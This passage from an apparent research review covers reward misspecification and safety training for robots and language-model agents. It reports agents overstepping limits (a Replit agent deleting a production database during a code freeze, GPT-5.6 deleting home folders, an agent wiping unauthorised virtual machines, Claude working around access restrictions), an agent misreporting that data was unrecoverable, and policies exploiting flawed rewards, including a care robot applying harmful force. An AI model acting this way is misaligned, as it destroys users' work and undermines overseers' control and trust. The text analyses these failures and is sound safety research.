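A policy could score well and still behave unacceptably. In one task, a care robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A policy trained on a language model's reward achieved at least 75% on the measure of success, which was the reward supplied with the simulator. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on the simulator's separate reward for human preferences, so the harm could have been detected even though the main score remained high.

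Two of the study's authors watched recordings from all four groups of tasks and rated how fully the robot had completed each task and, in three of the groups, how natural its behaviour looked. For simple arm movements such as pressing buttons, their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores closely, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 for care tasks and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

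These correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both involved in the project. The raters agreed well on whether a task was complete (0.83) but less well on whether the behaviour was natural (0.54). The measured force on the patient's arm does not depend on their ratings.

Nine of the 67 policies trained for humanoid robots scored above 75%, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether training was the cause, the researchers wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both scored comparably to the trained policies. The problem was therefore in the simulator's own reward, and a better reward writer or training algorithm would not have fixed it.

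Replacing the score with a judge that watches video introduces a different error. A person or a model watching the care robot cannot see how hard it is pressing. A vision-language model also graded some recordings in which the camera did not show the part of the scene that mattered, and this was discovered only when people inspected the recordings. The researchers recommend giving such judges the relevant measurements, which requires someone to decide that force is relevant.

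They expect the gap between scores and intended behaviour to widen as the methods improve, because task descriptions usually state the goal but leave out most of how to achieve it. They did not test this, but it fits the finding of Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards more thoroughly. A designer could prevent this injury by adding a limit on force. The international technical specification for robots that work alongside people lists such limits, so the hazard was well known before any language model wrote a reward for the task.

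## Safety rewards and incidents in deployed language models

Companies that release language models rarely publish the rewards they use in training. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it has described safety rewards for its chatbots and coding agents.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes an early safety reward that OpenAI researchers built from the kind of written rules that human graders follow. For a request that the model should refuse, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a response that briefly apologizes and says the model cannot help. It deducts a point for each flaw, such as a judgemental tone, and gives any answer with forbidden content the lowest score, 1. The researchers fitted the safety reward to rankings based on such rules and combined it with a separate reward for helpfulness.

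### Penalising the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to comply fully with requests it judges acceptable and decline the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail, using two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious. Its training had focused on the apparent intent of the request rather than on the dangerous details in the answer.

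The problem is worst for *dual-use* questions, whose answers have both legitimate and harmful uses. A company that trains its model to refuse every question about virology turns away students and researchers, but if the model answers every such question, it may give dangerous instructions to someone who hides their purpose.

OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, has two stages. The model first learns from example answers that either help fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer with the reward

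r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Two learned models supply these scores. A fully compliant answer gets s = 1, a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's written policy gets 0, and a borderline violation gets something in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer way to reach the user's goal.

The table applies the formula to four possible answers to a dual-use question, with invented scores.

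| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions, a clear violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed answer, a borderline violation | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| General overview, fully compliant | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Helpfulness cannot make up for a safety score of 0, which is an advantage over adding the two scores. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within the policy's constraints, but the formula does not enforce a constraint. In the table, the borderline violation earns more than the compliant overview.

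The formula can also reward risky answers. Suppose the safety model will score a detailed answer either 1 or 0, with probability p of a 0. The answer then earns 1 − p on average, which is more than the overview's 0.6 whenever p is below 40%. The reward never falls below zero, so a catastrophic answer scores the same as a safe but useless one, and a designer who considers a risk of nearly 40% too high cannot increase the penalty for catastrophic answers within this formula.

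### Results with and without the company's policy

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained with safe completions and the other with refusals. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones.

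They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, a released model trained with safe completions. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method. But that experiment changed both the example answers and the reward, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward formula.

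Helpfulness improved most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Adding general safety advice to every refusal would account for a gain of one point, because a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2.

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, in the controlled experiment, the safe-completion version was slightly less safe than the refusal version on malicious requests about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. A reward that tolerates useful borderline answers could produce this pattern, but they did not test that explanation.

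The main safety scores came from an automatic grader that applied OpenAI's policy, so any omission in the policy also affects the scores. In a second test, three to five human reviewers who were not shown the policy compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal-training answers as safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-training answer more helpful in 30%. The reviewers' judgements were therefore reasonably consistent with the policy on this subject, though they could still miss harms that take expertise to recognise.

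### Training coding agents to leave other people's work alone

A chatbot's reward can be based on the finished answer, but a coding agent may do harm before it reaches a correct result. OpenAI noticed that its Codex agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files as the agent worked. A simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can also lead to commands that delete data.

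OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes training GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user that made conflicting edits during each attempt. The agent earned a reward if it did not undo those edits. An equal penalty for undoing them would rank attempts in the same order.

The table combines scores from OpenAI's reports on successive models. The first column measures how well an agent avoids destroying a user's changes during ordinary coding tasks. The second measures how well it can undo its own work after a long session while leaving the user's intact. Scores from different reports are only roughly comparable.

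| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user's work in long clean-ups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – |

The first column shows progress, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same model with and without the reward, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from the reward. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.12 more than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes both the same reward and new instructions to clarify conflicting edits with the user, and either change could explain the improvement.

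The second column shows that the protection was narrow. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 when a user's edits interrupted its work but only 0.08 when it had to clean up after a long session. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI then trained its agents on this second situation too, and the score rose to 0.53. GPT-5.3-Codex undid its own changes perfectly in only 1% of the cleanup tests, so it may have scored low because it lost track of which changes were its own, not because the earlier reward was wrong.

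With GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautionary instructions and tried to train the same caution into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the resulting score of 0.83 as slightly below GPT-5.5's 0.88. If the scores are the shares of tasks the models passed, the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%.

OpenAI also measured how often the agent both completed the task and preserved the user's data. An agent that does nothing gets no credit on this measure, although it does on the score for avoidance alone. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 0.44.

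Published figures for Anthropic's models are also hard to connect to a particular reward. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* (hugobowne) reports that Claude Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18–25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6. The evaluators had written the start of the model's output in these tests, so the percentages do not estimate how often users would encounter such behaviour.

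### A deleted database and deleted home folders

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database of executive contacts. The investor Jason Lemkin had been building an app with it for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it.

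SFist (2025) reports that the agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without reliable access to what caused its behaviour. This agent had already been wrong about whether recovery was possible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which the live app used. The company's fixes included automatically separating the development and production databases, improving recovery and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. These are all safeguards around the agent, and no published account appears to link the deletion to a training penalty.

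A year later, several users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. One of them, the investor Matt Shumer, lost almost everything on a Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said most cases occurred when users had given the agent full access to the computer without a *sandbox*, which restricts it to certain files (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the agent had tried to change the user's home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

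If this explanation is right, the agent's main error was mispredicting what its command would delete. Even a perfect penalty for deleting personal files cannot stop an agent that predicts its command will delete only temporary ones, although training on similar situations might teach it to check first. A sandbox would have contained the damage in either case.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare and promised additional safeguards. The company counted "a handful" of cases but did not give the total number of sessions, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate. A brief summary in Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists new reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour among the later fixes. If that is correct, OpenAI expected training to help, but this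 does not show that a faulty reward caused the deletions.

### Agents that continue when they should stop

Before it released GPT-5.6, OpenAI had observed a different kind of destructive behaviour. An employee authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). When the agent could not find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those, although it had detected that the names did not match. The clean-up may have destroyed unsaved work.

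OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything not explicitly forbidden as allowed. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5 in simulations of the company's coding work, although the rate was low. It suspects that greater persistence is partly responsible, and observed that instructions emphasising persistence could make the problem worse.

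Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a form it should not have and working around access restrictions. The cases described in detail occurred during harmless tasks such as web searches and data collection, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary (2026). Most involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude, unable to finish a task as instructed, gets around the obstacle instead of stopping.

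Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It thought clearer instructions about permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures, but added that users give ambiguous instructions every day. It switched off live internet access in all internal evaluations while it checked its security and monitoring. Neither persistence nor unclear instructions show that a particular training penalty caused the failures.

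A reward that gives credit for finishing the task but penalises overstepping too little would likely make an agent too persistent. In the *TAP* experiments, ordinary GRPO made small models more harmful on benign requests, which shows that this can happen. But an agent could also become too persistent under a well-designed reward if its training tasks rarely included an obstacle at which it should stop, because it would have had little opportunity to learn when to do so.

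When a deployed agent causes harm, its developer could check whether the training reward scores the harmful attempt above one in which the agent stops and asks. If it does, the reward is specified wrongly. If it doesn't, training fell short or the agent misjudged the situation. Whatever the cause, a sandbox or a required approval might have prevented the harm. Outsiders can't run this check while the rewards remain secret.

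Auditing a reward can reveal the cause of unintended behaviour, as OpenAI showed in a case unrelated to safety. Its models had begun to mention goblins unusually often. The Deep Feed (2026) reports that OpenAI traced this behaviour to training for a "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward model gave higher scores to answers that named such creatures. The behaviour also spread to conversations that did not use this personality, where OpenAI had not applied the reward.

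## Tests of methods that learn the safety specification from people

If a designer tests a delivery robot in a town without gardens and writes only a crash penalty of 200, the designer hasn't specified whether the robot should avoid gardens. Ordinary training treats the missing penalty as zero. Another option is to treat the written rewards, labels or demonstrations that people supply as incomplete evidence of what they want. The robot can then ask for more evidence or act cautiously where it has none.

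### Treating the written reward as a clue

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write rewards that work in the setting they have in mind. The value of a path ξ is w·φ(ξ), where φ counts features such as crashes and metres of garden crossed, and w gives each feature a weight. If w̃ stands for the written weights, w* for the true ones and M̃ for the training environment, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is

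P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*·φ(ξ)]),

averaged over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. In words, designers are more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour they truly value in the training environment. A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*).

Suppose the training town has only the short and long routes, and the harm from a crash is equally likely to be 0 or 1,000. The designer chooses between two rewards, one leading to the short route and the other to the long route, and picks the second. With β = 1, a designer who considered crashes harmless would do this only 13% of the time, because the short route would be worth 9.9 and the long one 8. A designer who put the harm at 1,000 would do it almost always. The probability that the harm is 1,000 therefore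 rises from 50% to about 88%. The probabilities for garden damage do not change, because no route in the town crosses a garden.

The robot then chooses the path with the best outcome under the worst plausible reward. If the penalty for garden damage might be 0 or 5, the garden route is worth 9.5 or 4.5, so the robot takes the long route, which is worth 8 either way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes concerns a robot that optimises its proxy literally, and this robot does not.

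Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. A robot that took the written reward literally would drive through lava on its way to the target. When each terrain had its own feature, a robot using the method reliably avoided the lava. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings throughout training but one of them gave the same reading for lava as for the target. The robot then went to the target that both sensors identified.

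In a harder test, the robot had 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava feature. It still avoided lava, because many rewards that fitted the familiar terrains gave different values to the unfamiliar measurements. The method did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava as target before the robot could assess whether the reward covered it.

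A drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. The method also needs a reference point, which every candidate reward gives a value of zero. If the reference point is the starting position, a robot with enough uncertainty about everything else will stay there. The researchers instead used the average features from training. This worked best in their tests, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

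No people wrote rewards for these experiments, and the formula assumes that designers make random errors. The participants in Booth and colleagues' study instead shared a systematic habit of judging each state by itself. The method would draw wrong inferences from such rewards, because it assumes that the behaviour they produce in training is roughly what the designer wanted.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits an expert

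Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, start from an expert's behaviour and do not estimate probabilities. They keep every reward under which the expert's policy falls short of the best possible one by at most ε. The robot then solves

max over policies π of min over remaining rewards w of w·μ(π),

where μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature under π.

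In their example, an expert takes the top of two routes. The top route is worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice. The robot takes the bottom route instead of copying the expert, because the bottom route is worth 90 in the worst case and the top route only 70.

The experiment placed an expert on a 10 by 10 grid with four kinds of terrain and a robot on a 50 by 50 grid that added a fifth. The robot avoided the new terrain completely and used the other four in proportions similar to the expert's. The comparison policy was weak because it gave the new terrain a random weight.

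All weights must lie between −1 and 1. Demonstrations without the fifth terrain provide no information about its weight, so the robot plans as if it were −1. This lower bound is in effect a penalty that someone still has to choose. If each ordinary square carried a penalty of 0.1, the robot would cross one unknown square to avoid more than ten ordinary ones.

More demonstrations can reduce unnecessary caution. In a second task, a cart had to balance a pole on a track with a blue zone and a yellow zone. The cart first learned from an expert who had encountered only the blue zone and avoided it, and the cart then avoided both zones. When the researchers added demonstrations from an expert who had moved freely through the yellow zone, the cart used that zone.

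Both methods need features that separate harmful things from harmless ones. If the robot's camera cannot tell wet concrete from dry, every candidate reward assigns the two the same value, so planning for the worst candidate does not protect the wet concrete.

### Learning a cost from labelled trips

People can also watch the robot and label what it does. Labelling a whole trip takes less effort than labelling every step, but it does not show which step was unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) addresses this with RLSF, a method that learns the cost from labels after the designer supplies the task reward and the cost limit. RLSF divides each trip into segments, and an evaluator labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.

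RLSF gives every step the label of its segment and trains a classifier on the individual steps. A step gets a cost of 1 if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise. A more direct approach would multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is safe, but the product becomes very small over long segments, which makes training unstable. Even if every step has a 99% chance of being safe, the product over 500 steps is below 1%.

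With correct labels, an unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so the classifier always classifies it as unsafe. It can also classify harmless steps as unsafe. Suppose every delivery starts at the depot gate and 60 of 100 labelled trips end in damage. The gate then appears in more unsafe trips than safe ones, so the classifier marks it as unsafe. This error makes the robot too cautious. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it, provided the labels are correct and cover every state.

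Labeling shorter segments marks fewer safe steps as unsafe but takes more labels. RLSF collects labels only for trips that contain enough unfamiliar states. In seven tasks with one label per trip, it used about 650 to 4,200 labels. Tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step. The driving tasks did too, because early driving was so bad that nearly all longer segments would have been unsafe. One obstacle task used 7,892 trips of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million labels, which would take a person 91 days without a break at one label per second.

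*TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) also learns the cost limit. Each label covers a whole trip or part of one and shows only whether the robot stayed within the limit. After each step, the model estimates the probability that the trip is still safe, and the step's score is this probability divided by the previous one. A step that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 scores one third, and a harmless step scores 1. Multiplying all the scores gives the probability that the whole trip was safe. Training aims for at least 90% of trips to be safe.

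A simpler model that estimated the costs and the budget separately often led to unsafe policies. A trip is labeled unsafe whether its total cost is 30 with a budget of 25 or 130 with a budget of 125, so the labels can't be used to tell these cases apart. TraCeS avoids this problem but assumes that an unsafe trip stays unsafe whatever the robot does later.

Low and Kumar compared both methods with PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier and was given the true cost. The table shows the average reward, with the true cost in brackets, for five of their twelve tasks. The cost budget was 25, and each result is the average of eight training runs.

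| Task | True cost known | RLSF | TraCeS | Labelled trips, RLSF | Labelled trips, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circling | 46.6 (21.5) | 41.9 (1.6) | 43.2 (16.2) | 3,244 | 5,830 |
| Car, circling | 18.3 (23.5) | 14.3 (33.8) | 17.4 (11.3) | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,008 (2.1) | 2,469 (0.5) | 2,373 (22.4) | 4,349 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 (29.1) | 1,578 (20.4) | 1,611 (17.1) | 6,690 | 2,993 |
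| Two-legged walker | 2,682 (10.3) | 2,798 (0.3) | 2,211 (24.1) | 15,227 | 5,735 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below the budget in all twelve tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it in five. TraCeS aims to keep 90% of trips within the budget, which is usually stricter than keeping the average within it, so this result does not mean that a learned cost is better than the true one. TraCeS's reward was at least 79% of PPO-Lagrangian's in every task.

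The learned scores also depend on how much cost a trip can accumulate and still be labeled safe. Most of the blame fell on the steps around the point where the total cost passed 25, because a trip's label changed from safe to unsafe there. If people label trips safe until the damage becomes excessive, the robot learns to stay just below that level.

Chirra and colleagues reused costs learned with a simple point-shaped robot to train a four-legged one, without collecting new labels. The four-legged robot was about as safe as one trained on the true cost and earned 74% to 83% as much reward.

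In both studies, a script with access to the true cost supplied the labels, so the experiments included no human mistakes. RLSF should tolerate some random labeling mistakes. If a person labels single steps and overlooks damage to wet concrete 40% of the time, most labels for that damage are still correct and the classifier marks it as unsafe. At 60%, most labels are wrong and the classifier marks it as safe. If the person never notices a harm, it gets a cost of zero no matter how many trips they label.

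People can also compare trips in pairs. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, warn that the standard statistical model of such comparisons can underestimate danger because it learns the order of the costs but not their size. Suppose nine of a policy's ten trips cost 1 each and the tenth costs 100, for an average of 10.9. A model that estimates the tenth at 10 ranks all the trips correctly but gives an average of 1.9. If the limit is 5, the model also correctly classifies each trip as above or below it, but the policy would be approved even though its true average is more than twice the limit.

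Their remedy trains the model to place unsafe trips above the limit by an extra margin. They prove that this raises the estimated costs of unsafe trips, but not that the estimates reach the true values. A person or procedure still has to set the margin.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves an upper bound on the number of human judgements its method needs to get within ε of the best constrained policy. The bound grows roughly as 1/ε⁸ when ε is small, so halving the permitted error can multiply it by 256. The bound therefore doesn't show that a small number of judgements is enough, although the method may need far fewer in practice than the bound allows.

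### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

Demonstrations can reveal a constraint that nobody has written down. If competent couriers know a garden route worth 9.5 but always take a long route worth 8, something about the garden route is probably unacceptable. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which assumes that the task reward is known. The algorithm trains a policy, looks for the constraint that best separates the states this policy visits from those the experts visit, and retrains the policy under that constraint.

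Several constraints usually fit the same behaviour. A ban on the flowers, the lawn or the garden gate would explain why the couriers avoid a garden. Gardens that lie on no useful route are even harder to classify, since couriers would stay out of them with or without a rule. Demonstrations with many destinations help because more forbidden places then lie on shortcuts. The same paper therefore uses a version of the procedure that combines several tasks with different rewards.

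Earlier methods often found the forbidden places by letting the robot explore, or by using recordings of unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only safe demonstrations. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn from the demonstrations how actions change the robot's state.
2. Change the expert's actions slightly and predict where they would lead.
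3. Keep the imagined paths that would earn more reward than the expert's.
4. Train the constraint to mark those paths as forbidden.

A perfect expert would have taken a better path if one were allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that any better path must break the constraint at some step if the expert is optimal and the predictions are exact.

A test in four simulated mazes measured the overlap between the true forbidden region and the learned one, as a share of the area covered by either. The overlap averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also used possibly unsafe recordings. The test counted the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden for every method, so it measured how well each method ranked positions more than where it drew the boundary.

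On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE. On one four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 steps per 1,000 to 2.8. Another still averaged 15.3, which would be unacceptable if a single violation could injure someone.

When the researchers supplied the form of the constraint, such as a wall at an unknown position, one demonstration was sometimes enough. For the half-cheetah, the method placed the wall at −2.98, when the true position was −3. For a four-legged robot, it placed the same wall at −2.05, which closed off some safe ground. ICSDICE placed it at −3.99, which would have let the robot go past the true position.

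These results depend on a correct task reward. If couriers avoid a steep street because it is tiring, and the reward does not include effort, the method will infer that the street is forbidden. It will make the same mistake about a safe shortcut that the couriers have overlooked. Failing to infer a real constraint is more dangerous. If couriers routinely drive over wet concrete because none of them notices the damage, their demonstrations are evidence that it is allowed.

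Experts may also have different priorities. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups demonstrations by the experts' apparent priorities, learns separate reward weights for each group and infers the constraints that all the groups share. If one courier avoids busy streets because he prefers quiet ones, the method then need not infer that busy streets are forbidden.

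*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticizes methods that learn constraints from demonstrations or comparisons more broadly. These methods require people to separate the task from safety in advance, by supplying the task reward or by labelling task and safety preferences separately. But ordinary preferences mix several aims that nobody has listed.

### Asking about imagined situations

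Most of these methods learn about a danger only if it appears in the data. Some researchers have a person block dangerous actions while the agent trains. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, instead ask people about situations that a computer has imagined. Their method, ReQueST, uses a model of the environment to generate four kinds of behaviour:

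- behaviour about which several learned reward models disagree;
- behaviour with a high predicted reward, which may expose a mistake that an agent would exploit;
- behaviour with a low predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything already labelled.

A person labels each step good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward models learn from these labels. The agent starts work only after this training is finished.

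In a navigation test, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap during training but close to it in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without entering one, and its agent never fell into the trap. Two comparison methods, which used feedback only on states the agent had visited, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

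Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favour questions about imagined behaviour, and they gave ReQueST the rules of movement instead of making it learn them. When the final test used the same starting point as training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. In a car-racing game, it outperformed them even though the training and test conditions were alike. Questions about low-reward behaviour mattered most in that game because the car rarely left the road by chance.

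Simulated users answered all the questions. Learning which states are unsafe does not determine how large their penalty should be, and the researchers still set the penalties by hand. In the racing game, the agent received a reward of 10 for each new patch of road and a penalty of 1 for each unsafe step, so even an agent that predicted every label perfectly would drive off the road for nine steps to gain one extra patch.

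ReQueST also needs data for its model of the environment. The researchers collected it with random actions, which can be dangerous, but they suggest using safe demonstrations instead. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later tested the method in three-dimensional simulations and found about a tenth as many unsafe events as reinforcement learning typically involves. It adds that the number could come close to zero if people can avoid danger while recording the data.

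These methods still require people to recognise an unsafe state when they see one. They would probably label the behaviour of the care robot described earlier as good, because they cannot see how much force it uses, and the reward model would learn to reward that behaviour.

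## Tests of agents with no person to ask

A method that learns from people needs someone to answer, but a delivery robot working at night may have nobody to ask. Researchers have tried several methods that need less human help. The most demanding requires one person's attention for hours at the start of training, while others replace the person with a general rule against large changes or with a simple alarm.

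### A classifier that takes over from a person

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch every frame of an agent's early training. The person blocked any catastrophic action the agent proposed, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A classifier learned to imitate these decisions and then took over the blocking permanently.

The researchers chose a catastrophe for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. After about four hours of supervision per game, the classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

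An earlier Road Runner classifier had failed. Dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It waited for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a situation unlike the classifier's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

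For comparison, other agents were penalized for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them once the person had left. In Pong and Road Runner, these agents kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty exceeded the highest total reward that any agent achieved. In Pong, the likely reason was forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten as training continued. When the researchers stopped training and had the agent always take its most probable action, it attempted no catastrophes. Proofs about penalty size do not cover this failure because they describe the best policy, not an agent that is still learning.

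Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time required by multiplying the seconds per observation, the observations per catastrophe, and the number of example catastrophes the classifier needs. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. There were only 166 observations per catastrophe because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. An agent that has learned to avoid them produces about 100,000 observations for each one, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, and a person would need at least a year to watch them.

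These estimates are for catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment, which were the only kind in the experiments. A person supervising a car would have to intervene earlier, while the car could still brake.

### Asking for a reset when stuck

Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, present PAINT, a method for robots that can get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. Nobody has to watch the robot constantly, because a classifier estimates how likely it is that the robot can still recover, and the robot calls for a person when the estimate falls below 0.5. The person resets the scene and labels the states the robot has visited since the last reset.

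The labelling takes little work because a stuck robot stays stuck. Each trial has a recoverable part followed by an unrecoverable one, and the person only has to find the boundary by labelling the trial's midpoint, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. A trial of 100,000 steps takes about 17 labels. Training then gives every unrecoverable state a lower reward than any reward in the task.

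In simulation, a robot training to place a mug needed 80 resets and about 1,000 labels, and one training to insert a peg needed 124 resets and about 2,100 labels. Training lasted around 3 million steps. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many interventions. The half-cheetah, which gets stuck when it flips onto its back, needed about 750 resets and 8,700 labels, while a competing method used 3 million labels.

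PAINT requests help only after the robot is stuck. The robot learns which states are unrecoverable partly by entering them. This is tolerable if a mug ends up on the floor, but not if a pedestrian is injured.

The accompanying guarantee is also weak. If δ is the classifier's largest error on any state, the learned policy loses at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)², where ε is how far the reward for stuck states is set below the minimum reward, R_min. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and a negligible ε, the bound for an error of 0.01 is a loss of 200, but no policy can earn more than 100. The bound is informative here only if the error is below 0.005 in every state.

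The person's labels also determine which harms count. If the person labels only whether a robot is stuck, they would mark a situation where it has flattened a flower bed as recoverable, because the robot can still drive home.

### Penalising large changes of any kind

A general penalty on side effects needs no labels. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalise the agent for making states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline state, averaged over all possible states. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking a hundred vases makes many more states unreachable, so the penalty is larger. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is the same for one vase as for a hundred.

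*Attainable utility preservation* applies the same idea to goals instead of states, and *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) treats relative reachability as a special case. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and n is the number of auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still get from goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

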